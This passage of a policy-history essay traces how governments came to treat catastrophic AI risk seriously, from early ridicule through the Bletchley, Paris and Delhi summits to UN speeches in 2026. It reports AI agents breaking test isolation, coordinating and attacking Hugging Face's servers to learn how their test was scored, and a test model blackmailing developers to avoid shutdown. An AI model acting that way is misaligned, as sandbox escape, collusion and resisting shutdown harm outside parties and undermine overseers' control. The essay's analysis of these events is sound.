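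Astronomers had asked governments for telescopes, and atmospheric chemists had asked them to end the production of particular gases. A delegate convinced by Bostrom and Tegmark at the 2015 briefing would have had no comparable request to send home. It is more likely that campaigners did not yet know what to ask for than that they held back for fear of sounding ridiculous, because they were already saying in public that humanity might end.

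### How much the giggle factor explains

Many AI experts almost certainly ridiculed or dismissed fears of catastrophe between 2014 and 2016, since several did so in print. This probably reduced governments' interest, because officials who cannot judge a technology themselves depend on such experts. But an official who repeats an expert's sincere opinion because she believes it is not an example of the giggle factor, which requires that she privately disagree.

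There is very little evidence that worried officials kept silent to protect their reputations. Johnson's joke is suggestive, and Hibbard offered only a suspicion. AI risk probably stayed off agendas because experts told governments the danger was decades away, and the people who disagreed had not yet proposed anything governments could do about it. Ridicule probably made both problems worse by discouraging researchers from working on the question.

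Private records could change this judgement. American law allows confidential advice to a president to stay closed for up to twelve years after the president leaves office, so some of what Obama's staff wrote about superintelligence in 2016 may not open until January 2029. A memo advising colleagues to drop the subject because it sounded like *The Terminator* would be better evidence of the giggle factor than anything published so far.

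## How far AI has overcome ridicule since 2023

The UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, seven weeks after hundreds of experts and executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Britain had planned the meeting as a signature event of its presidency, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Secretary-General António Guterres told ministers that AI's "creators themselves have warned" of catastrophic and existential risks, as the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023) records. He offered no evidence of his own for those risks, so he was relying on the creators' authority.

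He also mentioned that ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022, had reached 100 million users in two months. Officials and the public discovered it at the same time, but it caused no large-scale harm, so it was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, though Kingdon's looser definition might include it. It probably mattered because officials could try it themselves. Until then, nearly everything they knew about AI's abilities had come from experts, most of whom had said the danger was decades away.

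Governments disagreed about what the problem was. Global News' *UN Security Council holds 1st meeting on AI* (2023) reports that China said AI should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it for censorship and repression. According to Digital Watch's *Insights from UN Security Council’s AI meeting, key takeaways* (2023), Russia's ambassador questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI at all and suggested several years of expert discussion elsewhere. Diplomats can raise that objection without saying whether they believe in the danger.

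Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, brought the Council the kind of modest request that campaigners had lacked before 2023. He said that there were no standards for testing advanced systems for misuse or safety flaws, and that governments should invest in developing them. A delegate would sound eccentric if she recommended a treaty on superintelligence to her government, but not if she recommended better testing.

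### What 28 countries signed at Bletchley

On 1 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They recognised the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable AI models, and mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Two days earlier, the G7 countries had published a code of conduct asking AI companies to watch for models that copy themselves. No intergovernmental text had ever included a comparable warning about self-replicating nanomachines.

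No accident had prompted either text, and the evidence that AI might escape human control was still mostly theoretical. AI developers' warnings and the British prime minister's willingness to act on them seem to have mattered more. The declaration's wording also helped, because a government that thought an AI takeover was nonsense could still sign out of concern about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

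Some of this language soon appeared in binding law. The EU's AI Act of June 2024 requires companies that make the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law, gives examples of these risks that include the Bletchley wording about control and the G7's about self-replication. The EU was already preparing the rules before the warnings of May 2023, so those warnings probably affected which dangers the law mentions more than whether there was a law.

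### A joint report and a UN panel

Governments at Bletchley also commissioned a review of the science from Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, had 96 contributors and an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Like the joint ozone assessment of 1986, the report made it harder for ministers to cite only the experts they preferred. But it could not settle how likely people are to lose control of AI. The report found that some experts considered this implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

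The UN moved more slowly. In 2023 Guterres appointed an advisory body of 39 people. It recommended a scientific panel and a regular forum, and governments endorsed both ideas in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The General Assembly created them in August 2025. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The process took less than three years, compared with twelve for the asteroid groups. In both cases, each step mostly involved states endorsing the one before.

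According to Johnson, in *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, the panel's preliminary report warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". The words "on its own" are important because UNESCO's 2021 recommendation contained nothing like them. The forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. Catastrophic AI risk therefore has a regular forum and an expert body, but shares both with other subjects. In Geneva, Guterres also asked for a pledge on child safety, money for poorer countries and renewable power for data centres.

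### Paris, Delhi and the renamed institutes

The Paris summit of February 2025 gave catastrophic risk less time than Bletchley had, even though the first *International AI Safety Report*, which governments had commissioned for the summit, had come out twelve days earlier. Evidence and authority were not enough to win attention. France had named the meeting the AI Action Summit, and its closing statement was mainly about access, jobs and energy. The American vice president, J. D. Vance, told the summit, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety."

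Vance made people who worry about safety sound timid rather than ridiculing the idea of an AI takeover, but that may put off an ambitious minister just as much. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement, though Britain complained that it included too little on national security and global governance.

Money and rivalry explain the change of mood better than ridicule does. The new US government wanted to win a race with China. China's DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable model three weeks before the summit, and President Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI.

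Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both continued to test advanced models, and in July the British one announced a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI under human control. The new names are weak evidence of the giggle factor. Officials apparently kept studying the risk under a more respectable name, but neither government said it was avoiding embarrassment, and both also wanted to drop subjects such as bias.

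India's AI Impact Summit of February 2026 drew many more governments than Bletchley had. Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its voluntary declaration, which focused on development and wider access. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States had backed the first *International AI Safety Report* but reportedly declined to back the second, published in the same month as the summit. The Bangladeshi news agency UNB had pointed out in 2025 that the British, South Korean and French summits produced only non-binding pledges, and the same was true of India's.

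### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

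Both sides can cite that last finding. The agents were not trying to seize power, and a sceptic can say that they were only pursuing a good result in a badly secured test. But hundreds of them worked together against an outside company, which nobody had asked them to do. This is much closer to what Bengio and others had warned of than anything officials could have cited in 2023.

| Birkland's condition | The Hugging Face attack |
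|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes. It was over in three days |
| Relatively rare | Yes, though other companies then reported similar incidents |
| Harmful, or revealing possible harm | Yes as a security breach; disputed as a sign of losing control |
| Concentrated on a place or community | Yes. It affected one company and the programmers who use it |
| Known to officials and the public together | Roughly. The details came out over six weeks |

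The attack meets these conditions far better than Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 did, and nearly as well as the Chelyabinsk explosion. Its timing also resembles Chelyabinsk's, because the panel had already published its warning and the Global Dialogue in Geneva had ended four days before the attack began. The attack therefore cannot explain why the UN has a panel or a forum, although it may explain why officials spoke more bluntly in September.

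### Who cited the attack

On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned the Human Rights Council about "AI that escapes its testing environment". The Agence France-Presse report in New Vision, *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief* (2026), took this as an allusion to Hugging Face. In the same sentence Türk mentioned AI that blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. Anthropic had reported similar behaviour in 2025 in a test with a fictional scenario, so Türk was combining a real event with an experiment. He also appealed to authority, saying he shared "the concerns of industry insiders" about an existential risk, according to The Straits Times' *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*. He wanted the countries that host AI companies to agree on red lines, with independent verification.

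Guterres devoted nearly half of his remarks to reporters on 16 September to AI, according to the UN's own account in Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). He named three existential threats and put "runaway artificial intelligence" first, ahead of the climate crisis and inequality. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him at length, but in its account he cites people who build AI, not the attack. He warned that isolated voluntary pauses that nobody could verify would not solve the problem. *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*, an Associated Press report in Business Standard, explains that he was referring to Dario Amodei's proposal, published four days earlier, to coordinate a slowdown.

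His language had changed less than the headlines suggested. In January 2025 he had told the World Economic Forum that the climate crisis and the ungoverned expansion of AI both threatened to upend life as we know it. The UN's summary of that September's Security Council debate, *10005th Meeting (PM)*, also records a warning that AI could pose an existential threat to humanity, especially in the military sphere.

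The attack may have influenced Guterres mostly through AI developers, who were the main group to mobilise after it. OpenAI paused some of its training, executives called for a slower pace, and Guterres then quoted these insiders. But developers had also seen their systems improve quickly throughout 2026, and might have spoken up without the attack.

On 25 September, two days after AI executives briefed the Security Council, the United States announced an agreement with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks. The United States called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two countries had already discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* mentions an earlier Reuters report of a plan for lower-level officials to meet in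 mid-September. So the attack probably affected what the two governments agreed to exchange more than whether they talked.

### From laughter to accusation

Comparing one politician's remarks at different dates is a fairly good way to see whether ridicule has weakened, because it removes the differences between politicians. At the Senate hearing of May 2023, Richard Blumenthal moved quickly from extinction to jobs. In September 2024 he stayed on the subject, telling another hearing that the prospect of machines as intelligent as people was "very far from science fiction".

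His later remark appears in *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for halting the development of superintelligence. The page collects similar statements by American politicians of both parties, many from the summer of 2025. In one, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene objected to a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. She refused to vote for "the development of skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Like the defence officials who warned of Terminators, she used a fictional label to demand attention for the subject rather than to dismiss it.

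The list shows that members of Congress from both parties could discuss the end of humanity in public without ruining their careers. It leaves out politicians who dismissed the danger, so it is not evidence of how common such statements are.

*Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, by the book's co-author Soares, describes private dinners at which people concerned about AI brought up the risk of terrorists using it. An elected official replied that he was much more worried about AI systems that improve themselves until they wipe out humanity, perhaps within three years. If the story is accurate, the official fits the giggle factor well. The campaigners also held back, choosing a milder danger that they thought he would find more acceptable. Each side may have been hiding its main worry from the other, as Kuran's citizens did.

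Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the anecdote supports his advice that campaigners should speak plainly. The official is anonymous, and politicians often agree with their dinner companions. Soares concedes that the sympathetic officials cannot solve the problem unless many more colleagues join them. The threshold model would predict this, but any campaigner whose private meetings had not yet produced a law would say the same.

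Speakers still expect some laughter. Bengio told the Geneva meeting that greater-than-human intelligence "sounds like science fiction, but it's a real possibility", and Altman made a similar concession to the Security Council. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, had earlier used the comparison to praise AI in general, including its use in detecting cancer. She said in *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly* (2025) that what "recently seemed like science fiction" was already changing people's daily lives.

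The most powerful opponents now rely more on accusations than on jokes. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that would suit it. In the week of Guterres's press conference, President Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX" and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Business Standard. He had been much more open to the idea in a 2024 podcast interview, remarking that some people say AI "takes over the human race".

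Critics made a similar accusation about pandemics, claiming that the World Health Organization had invented a danger. Nobody alleges a conspiracy about a subject that everyone finds silly, so Trump's language suggests that the warning has become politically important. The subject is still not safe for American officials to raise. A junior diplomat in 2015 might have feared that her colleagues would laugh at her, whereas one in 2026 might fear that the president would think her disloyal. Her silence would look the same to outsiders, but a respected scientist could do much less to end it.

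The UN officials who speak most freely about AI also have less to lose than most. Guterres is due to leave office at the end of 2026, and Türk spoke shortly before starting a second term. Neither has to win an election or defend an AI industry. Their speeches show that a senior UN official can now call AI an existential threat without becoming a laughing stock, but they are weak evidence that an ambitious minister in Washington could do the same.

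### What states did in the autumn

In late November a committee of the General Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). That article reports 47 abstentions, while Russian newspapers report 42. China, India and Brazil voted in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December.

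Russia's draft resolution formally supported the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, but the argument was over who should control the technology. Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) explains that the text opposes letting a handful of companies and states monopolise AI, calls for wider access for developing countries and excludes military uses. Three years earlier, Russia had questioned whether the Security Council should discuss AI at all. Its deputy ambassador summed up the resolution's message as AI for everyone and for good, which has little to do with catastrophe. Governments can spend a lot of time on AI while giving little attention to the possibility that people will lose control of it.

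Guterres continued to press the point on 24 November, when he asked the Security Council for common baselines for the most advanced systems, shared methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His request was a more developed version of the one Clark had made in July 2023.

The next step could take years, judging by the history of autonomous weapons. At the same meeting in 2023, Guterres wanted states to agree by 2026 on a binding ban on weapons that operate without human control. In November 2026 he was still urging them to start negotiating. The UN had just postponed discussion of rules for AI-based weapons until 2028, according to 72news.ru.

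### The nearest precedents

The risk from AI no longer has much in common with grey goo, although experts disputed the mechanism in both cases. The leaders of nanotechnology denied that runaway replicators were possible, whereas several leaders of AI say their own products could be catastrophic, so critics can't easily present the warning as the fantasy of outsiders. AI risk more closely resembles three dangers that governments took up.

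| | AI, 2026 | Atomic weapons, 1946 | Ozone, 1987 | Nuclear winter, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Disputed | Proved | Cause of the hole disputed | Disputed |
| Makers | Companies; divided | Governments | Companies; DuPont backed limits | Governments |
| Cost of preventing the harm | High | High | Moderate | High |
| Rivalry between states | Intense | Intense | Mostly commercial | Intense |
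| What states created | Panel, forum, incident channel | Commission, later dissolved | Treaty with binding cuts | Panel |

The institutions for AI most resemble those for nuclear winter. The General Assembly created a scientific panel on each, despite objections from states with the technology, and neither panel can order anyone to stop an activity. The politics of AI are closer to those of atomic weapons, a comparison Guterres made when he opened the General Assembly's debate in September. ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* quotes him saying that AI demands "the same clarity of purpose" that rivals showed in managing nuclear weapons during the Cold War. But the Soviet Union and the United States took 18 years after Hiroshima to agree on their first limit on testing, even though they had seen what the bomb did there.

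Supporters of a treaty on AI would rather copy the ozone agreement. As with CFCs, a few companies make the most powerful systems, and a joint scientific assessment already exists. But CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and the company expected to sell the substitutes. AI companies have no safer product ready to replace their most capable models. Guterres told the Security Council in 2023 that the finance industry expected AI to add $10 trillion to $15 trillion to the world economy by 2030. That forecast gives governments a strong reason to be cautious about limiting AI.

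Atmospheric scientists settled their dispute about the ozone hole by flying instruments into it. AI researchers can test whether today's systems deceive people or break out of a test, and such results have made the danger easier to discuss. They cannot yet test whether a much more capable system would permanently escape control. AI companies also own the systems and decide what outsiders may examine, whereas DuPont, which made chemicals blamed for the ozone hole, could not keep scientists out of the stratosphere.
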